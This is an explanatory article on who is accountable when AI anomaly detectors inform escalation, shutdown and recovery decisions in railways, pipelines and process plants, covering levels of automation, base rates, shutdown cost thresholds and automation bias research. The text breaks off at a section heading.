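# Human accountability when AI detectors inform escalation and recovery decisions in critical operations

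## From a detector's signal to a recovery decision

Human accountability in AI-assisted operations concerns who decides what to do when a monitoring system reports abnormal behaviour in equipment, and who must answer for the result. Power stations, pipelines, railways and warehouses depend on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, and their operators increasingly connect AI to it. Often the AI is an anomaly detector, which compares sensor or log data with a model of normal behaviour and raises an alert when the difference passes a threshold. Accountability means the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as an employer, a regulator or a court. It is hard to assign here because an alert usually passes through several people before it leads to an outcome. They are often in different places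 and sometimes in different companies, and most of them see only their own part.

### The path of one alert

Detecting a problem and recovering from it involves roughly seven stages: sensing, detection, alert, triage (judging whether the alert is real and how urgent it is), escalation (passing the problem to someone with more authority or expertise, or moving to a stronger response), action and recovery. Freight railways provide a well-documented example, although its detectors are conventional and don't use AI.

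The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2026) describes the typical North American sequence for an overheated wheel bearing. An infrared sensor beside the track measures the temperature of each bearing as the train passes. A reading counts as a defect if it is at least 170°F above the surrounding air or at least 95°F above the bearing at the other end of the same axle. An automatic radio announcement tells the crew the axle and the temperature, though railroads typically reserve it for readings above a set level so that crews do not tire of the announcements. Staff at the operations centre, who have earlier readings from the same components, judge whether the new one is reliable and agree on a response with the crew. Depending on the alert, the crew may stop the train and inspect the bearing from the ground for discoloration, leaking grease or damage.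 Their findings determine whether the train can move and how fast, and they write a report after the inspection.

Letting the train move again is a recovery decision, which is a decision about how to return an operation to a safe or working state, including when to restart it. This decision is harder when the inspection contradicts the detector. For trains with specified loads of hazardous material, the industry's recommended practice sets out in advance what to do. Even if the crew finds nothing wrong with the bearing, the train may go no faster than 30 mph until it has passed the next detector or reached a terminal for a mechanical inspection. If the same car also sets off the next detector, the crew must remove that car from the train.

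In a process plant, the control-room operator is usually the first to see an alarm. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing the unexpected* that plants typically do not automate recovery from alarms because alarms can have so many different causes. In their experiment, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, only a field operator could repair a cooling fault. The control-room operator had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down for 18 minutes, by which time the experimenters assumed the field operator would have finished the repair.

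Job titles vary between industries, but the work usually divides along these lines.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Instruments record temperature, pressure, vibration, images or log entries | Nobody at that moment; maintenance staff keep the instruments calibrated |
| Detection | Software tests the data against a limit or a model | Nobody at that moment; a vendor or in-house team built the model and set the threshold earlier |
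| Alert | A message arrives on a screen, by radio or in a report | Control-room operator, remote analyst or vehicle crew |
| Triage | Someone judges whether the alert is real and urgent | Control-room operator or remote analyst |
| Escalation | The condition goes to someone with more expertise or authority | On-call engineer for the diagnosis, shift supervisor for the authority |
| Action | Someone slows, isolates or stops the equipment | Control-room operator, field staff or crew; in an emergency, under an incident commander |
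| Recovery | Someone judges the equipment safe and restarts it | Shift supervisor or site manager, on engineers' advice |

### How a detector arrives at an alert

The 170°F rule is a fixed alarm limit. An engineer can look it up, dispute it and explain it to a train crew in one sentence. Its weakness is that the same limit applies in every condition. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026), which deals with signals that repeat in cycles, illustrates this with a limit of 2.5. Someone would have to adjust that limit by hand for each signal, and it would still miss an anomaly that occurred while the signal was low, because even the abnormal value stayed under 2.5.

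An AI anomaly detector replaces the single number with a model of normal behaviour. In one common design, engineers train a neural network to reproduce the readings it receives. The network reproduces familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the size of its reconstruction error can serve as a score for how abnormal a reading is. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) describes a detector of this kind that raises an alert whenever the error exceeds a threshold T*. The developers set T* by testing candidate values on a separate validation dataset and choosing the one with the best F1-score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are true) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the detector catches).

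That is a sensible default for research, but F1 does not reflect how serious a missed fault is compared with a wasted call-out, which can differ enormously between a pump and a reactor. A plant that accepts the developer's threshold also accepts the developer's trade-off between missed faults and wasted call-outs, whether or not anyone at the plant has considered it.

Other detectors compare new data with the historical record more directly. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes TAMIS, a system at the French electricity producer EDF that uses three years of history. One of its two component detectors measures how far a new value extends beyond past extremes. The score is 0.5^(K−1) − r × 0.5^K, where K is the new value's rank among the extremes, with 1 for a new record. For a new record, r is the old range divided by the range including the new value.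 In an invented example, a station's daily peak has always been between 100 and 200 megawatts. A peak of 210 gives K = 1, r = 100/110 and a score of about 0.55, while a peak of 300 gives r = 0.5 and a score of 0.75. The score measures how unusual the day's peak is, but not what caused it or whether the cause is dangerous.

This gap between unusual and faulty appears in data from the Blayais nuclear site in France, where river debris can clog the cooling-water filters and force an automatic reactor shutdown. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran 29 detection methods over 25 years of hourly data from the site. Most methods found the obvious clusters of clogging events, but few caught the isolated ones. Many also raised the same false alarms, two of which coincided with scheduled shutdowns of one reactor,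 which were unusual but not faults. Another came in March 2007 during high river flow and a peak spring tide, conditions that favour clogging. No shutdown followed, and the researchers suggest that staff may have intervened in time. If so, the alert was correct even though it was counted as a false alarm. EDF has not put any of these methods into operation.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

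A detector can raise a false alarm, which is an alert when there is no fault, or it can miss a real fault. Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of real faults that produce an alert. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effects and can also delay detection. *Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that the delay grew exponentially as the threshold rose from the 75th to the 97.5th percentile.

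How many alerts are worth acting on depends less on sensitivity than on how rare faults are. Suppose that one time window in 10,000 contains a real fault, and that a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million windows there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 99 of them. The remaining 999,900 windows are normal, but 1% of those, or 9,999, raise an alert as well. The operator receives 10,098 alerts, of which 99 are true. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true, is 0.98%, or about 1 in 100. In general,

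positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where s is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the base rate, meaning the share of windows that contain a fault.

A perfect detection rate would raise the share of alerts that are true only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%, and for half of all alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The assumed base rate is close to that of the Blayais record used by Parrino and colleagues, which contains 20 events that triggered a shutdown in 223,000 hourly points, or about 1 in 11,000. With hourly windows, the example gives one false alarm every four days and one real fault every fourteen months, so an operator would deal with about a hundred false alarms between faults. The count at an actual plant would differ because alarms cluster and a real fault usually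 lasts for several windows, but the imbalance would remain wherever faults are this rare. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner bodies, tells operators to understand how false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.

The example also assumes that the 99% and 1% rates hold in the field, which is doubtful. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium thermal-hydraulic facility, using disturbances designed to represent an attack. On the simulator, with false alarms held to 0.1%, the classical detectors had a detection rate of 1.00 on six of seven disturbances. On data from the real facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied across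 detectors and disturbances, and the neural networks did worst. A vendor's simulator figures are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform in a control room.

A detector's performance can also decline after installation if the plant changes, for example through a new pump or a different load pattern, and the training data no longer represent it. Engineers call this model drift. At EDF, Vautier and colleagues trace most of TAMIS's false positives to conditions unlike those in its training data. When they applied a model trained on EDF's initial monitoring data to a separate set of thermal-plant series, its accuracy score fell by about 34%, and the score of one of its component detectors, used alone, fell by 53%. The false-alarm rate measured at commissioning may therefore not hold in later operation.

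### Systems in use

TAMIS is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends but nothing happens until a person acts. It checks the next day's production forecasts, not machine sensors. Each day it scores and ranks the forecasts and sends a short report of the most abnormal cases to EDF's experts, who decide what to investigate. Before TAMIS, the main difficulty was the volume of alarms, and according to Vautier and colleagues, the experts found triage more efficient with the ranked report. The experts' verdicts also become labels for retraining the model, so wrongly dismissing an alert can make similar alerts less likely later.

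The Norwegian energy company Equinor (2026) reports that its AI monitors over 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors to predict failures and maintenance needs, and it values the benefit at 120 million dollars since 2020. IMD, a Swiss business school, says the underlying models spot anomalies in sensor data. Equinor calls this predictive maintenance, which suggests that the system advises maintenance staff, but Equinor does not say in its statement who receives the alerts or whether any alert can stop a machine.

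Railways have published more about who does what. Norfolk Southern, a large US freight railroad, photographs passing trains from trackside portals, taking about 1,000 images per car, and runs 75 algorithms over the pictures. These algorithms look for known defects rather than departures from a normal pattern, but their alerts follow the same path. *Next-Level Safety and Efficiency* (Luczak, 2025) reports that critical findings go to a "wayside health desk" at the operations centre. For the most severe defects, the desk tells the crew to stop the train safely and inspect the car on the ground. The crew sends back photographs. After validating the condition, staff decide whether to set the car aside nearby, move it at reduced speed to the next repair point or leave it for scheduled repair. At the Canadian railway CN, where the AI is also only advisory, qualified railcar mechanics receive the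 alerts and decide whether a car needs attention at once or can continue to the next inspection point.

Norfolk Southern counted more than 25,000 defects in 2024, of which 85 were critical. The company calls its false indications "very low" but gives no number, so outsiders cannot calculate the positive predictive value. A newer, wheel-only inspection system went live in Indiana in November 2025. It flagged a cracked wheel, and according to Norfolk Southern's *Introducing the Wheel Integrity System*, staff confirmed the crack before the railroad took the car out of service.

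Some equipment acts automatically, with or without AI. A slide fence is a set of wires beside a track. The Minnesota Department of Transportation explains that when falling rock breaks a wire, the interrupted circuit changes the signals to keep trains out of the section. Staff must still inspect the site to find out whether rock is blocking the line or has damaged it. AI is moving into similar roles. According to CISA, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies locally and maintain a known safe state.

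The person who presses a button or picks up a radio may not be the one who makes the decision. Desk staff at Norfolk Southern follow a protocol that prescribes a stop for every top-tier defect, and experts at EDF never see anomalies that fall below the daily report's cut-off. Who, then, makes the decision, and at which stage?

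## Where decision support ends and automated action begins

The boundary between decision support and automated action depends partly on how designers divide the work between the person and the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes that division with a ten-level scale, developed for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table below follows the later wording in *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard. The right-hand column applies each level to an invented leak detector on an oil pipeline. The detector compares the flow entering a section of pipe with the flow leaving it, and a controller in a distant control room can close valves at either end.

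| Level | What the system does | The leak detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance with the response | The controller works out what to do |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every response: recheck the meters, send a crew, lower the pressure, close the valves |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | The screen lists only lowering the pressure and closing the valves |
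| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen recommends closing the valves |
| 5 | Executes an action if the user approves | The valves close when the controller presses "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then executes | The valves close in 60 seconds unless the controller cancels |
| 7 | Executes, then informs the user | The valves close and a message appears |
| 8 | Executes and informs the user only on request | The valves close and the controller finds out by opening the log |
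| 9 | Executes and informs the user only if the system judges it necessary | The valves close and a message appears only for large leaks |
| 10 | Acts autonomously | The valves close and the controller has no part in it |

Levels 1 to 5 are decision support because nothing happens until the controller acts. Automated action begins at level 6, where and above which the valves close without anyone's approval.

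The scale describes how a response is chosen and carried out but barely covers detection. A detector that sounds an alarm and suggests nothing is at level 1, even though software has done all the monitoring. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) filled this gap by splitting the work into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On the pipeline, meters acquire the data, software analyses them, the controller chooses the action and motors turn the valves. This is still decision support, although three of the four stages are largely automatic. But automating the analysis affects the controller's choice, because the controller never sees an imbalance that the software has classed as normal.

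Evidence is mixed on whether the level of automation predicts how well people and machines perform together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people carried out a dynamic control task. Automating the execution stage helped most while everything worked, but it made recovery worse when the automation failed. People and the computer did significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone, so a middle level of automation is not necessarily a safe compromise. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study process control, agree with Kaber that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels and stages are therefore more dependable for recording who does what than for forecasting results.

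### What happens if nobody responds

Suppose the controller is on the telephone for three minutes when the detector reports a leak. At level 5, a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the action, so oil keeps flowing until she looks at the screen. At level 6, a human is on the loop, meaning that the action goes ahead unless a person stops it, so the valves close after a minute. A designer choosing between the levels is therefore choosing whether an unattended alert will risk a longer spill when the leak is real or an unnecessary shutdown when the alert is false.

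The same test applies when the labels mislead. A system could ask for approval and then act anyway if none arrives within five minutes. The screen shows an "approve" button, but the controller is on the loop, because the shutdown goes ahead if she does nothing. The FAA chapter recommends that an automated system make clear whether the user or the computer should perform a task at a given time. A controller who believes the valves will close only if she approves, when they are about to close anyway, cannot use her veto properly.

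A veto also has to allow enough time to decide whether to use it. If the controller needs four minutes to compare the meters and call the pumping station, a 60-second window forces her to decide before she has finished checking. At level 7 and above, she can only reverse an action already taken, which works for a valve but may not work for a chemical reaction.

### Why plants already automate some responses

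Process plants had automatic shutdowns long before anyone connected AI to them. A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic unit and a final device such as a valve, and it moves the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers call this action a trip. An interlock instead blocks a command that could start a hazard, such as one to open a pressurized vessel.

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that trip systems should be sufficiently independent of the ordinary control system. They should also show that a trip has occurred and that the necessary actions followed, which puts a typical trip at level 7. A trip should not reset itself unless the plant can justify it. The stop is therefore automatic, but someone normally has to reset the system before operation resumes.

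Time is the main reason for automating the stop. HSE's guidance is that an alarm's setting should give the operator time to assess the situation and act. A simple budget shows whether it does:

time available = (danger limit − alarm setting) / rate of change.

Suppose a vessel becomes dangerous at 20 bar, its alarm sounds at 17 bar, and the pressure is rising by 0.5 bar a minute. The operator has six minutes. If he needs one minute to notice the alarm, two to find the cause and one to open a valve, and the pressure takes another minute to respond, he has a minute to spare. If the pressure rises by 2 bar a minute, he has only 90 seconds for the same five-minute response. Lowering the alarm to 14 bar would give him only three minutes and make the alarm sound more often in normal running, so a vessel whose pressure can rise this fast needs an automatic trip.

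If an anomaly detector picks up an unusual pattern 20 minutes before the pressure reaches 17 bar, a person has time to investigate, and the trip remains as a backstop. That is a strong argument for using AI as decision support. But early signs of a fault are usually fainter, so catching them means more false alarms.

The other reason is that people do not respond reliably enough. HSE says that in a well-designed system, analysts typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of all three, may reduce this to one in a hundred, but no lower.

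Engineers use these figures in layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how often an accident would get past every safeguard. They multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed. For example, a tank might overfill once in ten years if nothing intervened. An alarm with an operator who fails one time in ten reduces this tenfold, to once in 100 years. A separate automatic shut-off that fails one time in a hundred reduces it another hundredfold, to once in 10,000 years.

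Regulators limit how much risk reduction a plant may claim for an operator's response. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for its inspectors, an alarm and its operator count as a low-integrity safety function if they reduce the risk by a factor of up to ten. A plant that claims more must treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment together as a safety instrumented system under BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems. The limit is similar for the ordinary control system, which by definition includes the operator's actions. According to a presentation by HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), a plant may claim a factor of less than ten for that system as a layer of protection.

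The one-in-ten figure is a planning convention, not a measurement from the control room that relies on it. HSL notes that the international version of the standard gives little or no help with including human factors in the analysis. The figure also depends on conditions that an AI detector may not meet. HSE, drawing on an industry guide, says that each safety-related alarm should have a clear written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and that operators should be trained in it. An alert that flags a reading as unusual without giving a cause has no such response. If the detector reads the same sensors as the control system, a faulty sensor could also disable both. On these criteria, a plant would struggle to justify even a factor of ten for an operator who receives unexplained anomaly alerts.

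Process plants automate the response to some of their most dangerous conditions. This seems to conflict with the FAA's advice that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. The two positions are compatible because a high-risk condition can leave little uncertainty about what to do. A pressure of 20 bar is dangerous whatever caused it, and engineers have worked out the safe response in advance. The FAA also advises that users should be able to override automation, except when they have too little time to decide. An anomaly alert usually involves much more uncertainty than a pressure limit, and often allows more time to decide.

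### The probability at which a shutdown pays

Whether an uncertain alert justifies a shutdown depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the fault is real. Let C_false be the cost of a needless shutdown, and let C_miss be the extra loss from carrying on when the fault is real. Then the expected cost of the wrong choice is

- (1 − p) × C_false for shutting down,
- p × C_miss for carrying on.

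Shutting down is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a needless shutdown costs $200,000 and a missed failure costs $10 million, a plant should shut down when the probability of failure exceeds 200,000 / 10,200,000, or about 2%. It should therefore shut down even when an alert is 95% likely to be false, because a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a needless shutdown.

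An alert that is true 1% of the time, like those in the earlier base-rate example, falls below the threshold. Shutting down on every such alert would cost an average of $198,000 per alert in needless stoppages, while ignoring them all would cost $100,000 per alert in missed failures. Neither is attractive, and a check can be much better than both. Suppose that an inspection costs $5,000, finds 90% of real faults and wrongly reports a fault in 10% of healthy cases. If the plant shuts down only when the inspection finds something, the average cost per alert is as follows:

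- $5,000 for the inspection,
- $10,000 for the real faults that it misses,
- $19,800 for needless shutdowns.

The total is $34,800. An adverse inspection result raises the probability of a real fault from 1% to about 8%, well above the threshold, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. The calculation holds only if the inspection finishes before the damage occurs, so the first step is to establish how much time is available.

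The formula requires a probability, which most detectors do not produce. A TAMIS score of 0.75, for instance, does not mean that a fault is 75% likely. To use the threshold, plant staff have to find out what share of past alerts with similar scores proved true. Where faults are rare, there may be few true alerts to learn from, and that share can change when the plant changes.

Whoever supplies the two costs also makes part of the decision, long before any alert arrives. A threshold of 2% means accepting up to 50 needless shutdowns to prevent one failure. If an analyst decides that the failure could injure people nearby and puts its cost at $100 million, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the alert that justified only a check now justifies an immediate shutdown, even though the detector and controller are unchanged. If a manager instead counts only the company's uninsured losses and enters $2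 million, the threshold rises to about 9%, and even the adverse inspection result, at 8%, no longer justifies stopping the plant.

This matters particularly because the losses fall on different people. The company pays for a needless shutdown, whereas neighbours and workers may bear much of the harm from a missed one. A controller who follows the resulting rule is applying somebody else's judgement about how to weigh those losses. The engineer who sets the detector's alert threshold also makes such a judgement, because the controller is never asked to decide about events below it. A named person should therefore be responsible for choosing these numbers, just as one should be for the valve.

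### The case for automated action, premise by premise

The arguments for letting a detector act by itself are that some faults develop faster than people can respond, that software applies the same rule every time, and that people make mistakes, especially under pressure.

Speed is a reason to automate action only where the time available is shorter than the time a competent person needs to respond. This is true of a vessel whose pressure rises by 2 bar a minute, but not of a bearing that wears out over three weeks. Many of the faults that AI detectors look for develop slowly, and early warning is often the reason for installing the detector.

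Consistency is valuable when the rule is right, but software with a wrong rule repeats the mistake each time the conditions recur, and a company that has installed the same model at 40 sites may repeat it at all 40. Two operators with different experience might instead disagree. HSE's concern about common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, applies here. Its guidance recommends using different technologies for different protective functions.

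HSE's one-in-ten figure supports the claim about human error, but the comparison is often incomplete because the figure counts only failures to act when action is necessary. It leaves out needless actions, which are the main weakness of a detector that produces a hundred alerts for every real fault. Automation also doesn't eliminate human error. According to the FAA chapter, automation failures often come from setup mistakes, so some errors move from the operator to the people who choose the limits, install the sensors and maintain the software. Those people can work without an alarm sounding and have colleagues check their work, which is an advantage of automation if somebody does the checking.

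Even if all three claims hold, the conclusion follows only if the automatic response does little harm when the detector is wrong. This assumption fails in several situations.

#### Irreversible actions

Closing a pipeline valve costs money, but the controller can open it again. Injecting an inhibitor, a substance that slows or stops a reaction, is one of the protective actions HSE mentions, and it can permanently ruin the batch. An irreversible action has a higher C_false in the formula, so it needs stronger evidence. This favours dividing the response into steps. A detector might lower the pressure or slow a machine by itself when the probability of a hazard is still fairly low, while a person or a trip that works from a direct measurement would take the irreversible step. The exception is a hazard that develops so fast that the milder step would come too late.

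#### Shutdowns that are themselves dangerous

Switching off is not always safe. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating the plant or cutting the power, from active protection, which has to keep working, such as emergency cooling. A reactor whose contents continue to generate heat needs that cooling after the main process has stopped. An automatic response that cut power to the whole unit could stop the cooling and cause an accident.

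The formula can include this danger. Suppose one needless shutdown in a hundred leads to a $50 million accident. That adds $500,000 to the average cost of a needless shutdown, bringing it to $700,000, and raises the action threshold from 2% to about 6.5%. One in a hundred would be pessimistic for most plants, but the example shows how much the threshold depends on a risk that a calculation of lost production would leave out.

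#### Faults outside the training data

A pressure trip responds directly to dangerous pressure, so it does not need to recognise the fault behind it. A trained detector may score a fault unlike anything in its historical data too low to raise an alert, and may give a harmless new operating pattern a very high score. If the detector had authority to act, errors of this kind, such as the false alarms during scheduled shutdowns at Blayais, would have physical consequences.

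The FAA chapter assigns tasks in unpredictable environments to people because such tasks need flexibility. That is reasonable, but a person will not necessarily handle a new fault well. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, note that designers often keep people in the loop to handle unexpected events, even though those people may be unable to do so. A controller who has never seen the fault, and who sees only what the detector shows, has little basis for adapting her response. She may still know that a contractor is flushing the line that morning, or be able to ask a technician to read a gauge. The case for keeping her in the decision depends on her having access to such information and enough time to use it.

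There is a good case for automated action when a direct measurement shows the danger, people cannot respond in time, and engineers know that the response leads to a safe state. Most ordinary trips (automatic protective shutdowns) meet these conditions. An AI anomaly detector rarely provides a direct measurement of the danger. The case for letting it act alone is stronger when the action is mild and easy to reverse, and when the plant has measured how often similar alerts were correct.

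### Twenty seconds and one source of information

Companies can avoid much of this argument by having the system recommend an action and leaving the choice to a person, but whether that person really has a choice depends on the circumstances. In a harder version of the pipeline example, the system recommends closing the valves, and the controller has 20 seconds to approve before a spill reaches a river. If she does nothing, the valves stay open. The flow figures on her screen come from the same detector that made the recommendation, and she has no other meters, no camera and no time to call anyone.

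By the definitions used here, this is decision support with a human in the loop. The controller can refuse a recommendation, and her refusal would take effect, but she cannot tell a true recommendation from a false one. Douer and Meyer observe more generally that a person may have to decide entirely on input from automated functions that she cannot evaluate independently, and that simply putting her in the loop does not guarantee her a meaningful role.

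Suppose she approves 80% of recommendations. Because she cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, she approves about 80% of each. She prevents a fifth of the needless shutdowns, but only by letting a fifth of the real leaks continue. No approval rate makes the decisions more accurate. Her best policy is to approve every recommendation if the share of true ones is above the action threshold, and to refuse every one if it is below. An engineer could have programmed either policy in advance. Requiring her approval adds a delay and the possibility that she will miss the message.

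There are two objections to this conclusion. The first is that a controller always has some independent knowledge. She may remember that the same detector gave a false alarm after a pump change an hour ago, which could justify a refusal. In such cases she has some influence, although 20 seconds is not long to recall the event and judge whether it is relevant. The second objection is that she is right to approve when a written procedure requires it. She may well be right, but then whoever wrote the procedure made the choice. This is deliberate for safety-related alarms, where the response is meant to be the same every time and the operator therefore has almost no discretion.

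If the company wants the valves to close whenever the detector recommends it, an automatic trip would close them faster and make clear that the people who set the threshold made the decision. If it wants the controller to decide, it has to give her a way to check the recommendation and enough time to do so. She could check it against a pressure gauge that does not feed the detector, and an earlier alert, ten minutes before the oil could reach the river, would give her time to read the gauge.

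## Automation bias and its opposite, disbelief in alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking other available evidence, such as an independent pressure gauge. It leads to two kinds of error. A pipeline controller makes a commission error when she follows a wrong alert or recommendation from the leak detector, and an omission error when she misses a leak because the detector did not flag it. Controllers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert.

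| The leak detector | The controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a leak that does not exist | Closes the valves without reading the gauge | Commission error |
| Raises no alert during a real leak | Keeps pumping without reading the gauge | Omission error |
| Reports a real leak | Assumes a false alarm and keeps pumping | Disbelief in a correct alarm |
| Raises no alert, and there is no leak | Rechecks every gauge anyway | Wasted effort |

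### What daily experience teaches an operator

Researchers who study warnings distinguish compliance, which is how a person responds to an alert, from reliance, which is how a person responds to the absence of one. An operator complies by stopping a pump when the alarm sounds, and relies on the alarm by not checking the gauges while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance because the operator learns that most alerts don't signal a real problem. After many false or trivial alarms, people respond slowly or stop responding, which is commonly called alarm fatigue. Misses reduce reliance because the operator learns that something can be wrong even when no alarm sounds.

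Operators lose trust in a detector's alerts faster than in its silence, because they see far more false alarms than misses. The operator in the earlier base-rate example gets a false alarm about every four days but would wait 114 years, on average, for a miss. Even if the detector caught only half of all faults, a miss would come only once in 27 months. In experiments on a simulated supervisory task, failures of an aid affected people more than a run of correct operation did, so a single miss may well have a noticeable effect. But most operators will see few misses, and over years of ordinary work they will learn to distrust alerts and trust silence. The same person can therefore dismiss a true alarm and overlook a leak that the detector didn't flag.

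Automation bias and disbelief in alarms are both partly reasonable. If one alert in a hundred is true, an operator who expects the next one to be false will usually be right. In the same example, the probability of a fault when there is no alert is about one in a million, which is too low to justify spending a shift rechecking gauges. Operators go wrong when they treat these general odds as a finding about the case at hand, even though evidence about that case is on the next screen.

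### Complacency as a problem of attention

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, but it concerns how a person monitors an automated system rather than how they decide. It means checking the system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A controller who reads the independent gauge once a shift when she should read it every hour is complacent even if no leak occurs, but she makes an omission error only if there is a leak that the detector does not flag.

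Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after the automation had been working correctly for a period. They link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. Under the definition used here, errors of either kind can be automation bias if the person had other evidence and did not check it.

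*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed a single explanation based on attention. Complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with an automated one for their attention. People tend to attend to the manual tasks because those stop when neglected, while the automated task appears to continue by itself. The same explanation can cover commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. A busy operator may not read the gauge that contradicts the recommendation, or may look at it without taking in the contradiction.

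If attention is the cause, a system can mislead even an operator who has little trust in it. Warning operators that the system is fallible may then do little to help, because the warning addresses their trust rather than their attention. The best-known experiment on automation bias offers some evidence on this point.

### The founding experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates, half of them with the aid, used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each,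 100 events required a response. The aid failed to announce six of these events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

Of the six events the aid did not announce, aided participants missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while the unaided group missed 0.18 (3%). Aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one participant followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

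In the experiment that Skitka and her co-authors reported in 1999, the aided group gave more correct responses over all 100 events than the unaided group, 88.67 against 83.68. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. Skitka and her co-authors summarise the result as better performance without the aid, but that is true only of those 12 events.

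The value of the aid therefore depends on how much those 12 events matter. If each counted as much as 1.8 ordinary events, the two groups would perform equally well, and at any higher weight the unaided group would do better. Plant managers cannot assume that both kinds of event matter equally, because the unfamiliar faults that a trained detector tends to miss are also those for which staff have no practised response.

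Participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing 82% on average when its instructions were correct 94% of the time. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were in front of them. A failure to compare the two sources explains this better than excessive trust does. The result also suggests that warning staff that the system can make mistakes will achieve little by itself, because the experimenters had already given participants that warning.

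In a further experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events (omission errors) and to follow wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One likely reason is that an instruction can remind trained people to check, but an unannounced fault gives them no prompt to do so.

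A fall in commission errors is also ambiguous. People may have become better at telling right instructions from wrong ones, or they may have become less willing to follow any. Someone who ignored every instruction would make no commission errors. A company that evaluates such training therefore has to count both the wrong alerts its staff follow afterwards and the correct ones they dismiss.

### From students and radiologists to control rooms

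These percentages can't be used to predict how operators would behave in a control room. The students had brief training and nothing at stake, and their aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, whereas a plant operator may go months between failures that matter. The gauges in the experiment were also guaranteed to be right, so it was clear what the participants should have done. In a plant, the gauge can be wrong, so an operator who believes the detector over the gauge is sometimes correct.

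Studies of professionals show that experience does not reliably protect against these errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. A radiologist judges one image at a time and can return to it, whereas a controller watches a process that keeps changing while she thinks, and most of her alerts may be false. It is reasonable to expect trained operators to be susceptible to the same errors, but not at the same rates.

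Recent experiments come closer in some respects. The 2025 formaldehyde plant simulation described earlier used an industrial task with realistic alarms, though most participants were students. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) used a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to examine how the kind of error an imperfect aid tends to make affects trust and dependence, which matters to anyone who sets an alert threshold. Neither experiment reproduces the effect of several years of false alarms on one's own equipment. Evidence of that effect has to come from accidents, and the best-documented one involved a conventional leak detector.

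### Seventeen hours at Marshall, Michigan

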